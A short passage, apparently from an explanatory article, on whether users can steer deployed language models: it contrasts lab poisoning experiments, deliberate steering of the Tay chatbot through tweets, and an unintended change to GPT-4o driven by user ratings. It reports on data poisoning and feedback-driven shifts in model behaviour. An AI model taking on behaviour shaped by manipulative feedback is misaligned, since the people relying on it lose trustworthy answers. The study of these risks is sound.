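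The experiments also all used the researchers' own copies of models. People deliberately steered Tay, a deployed chatbot that learned from its users, but they did it with tweets rather than ratings. The change to GPT-4o shows that ratings can alter a deployed model, but the users who gave those ratings weren't trying to alter it.
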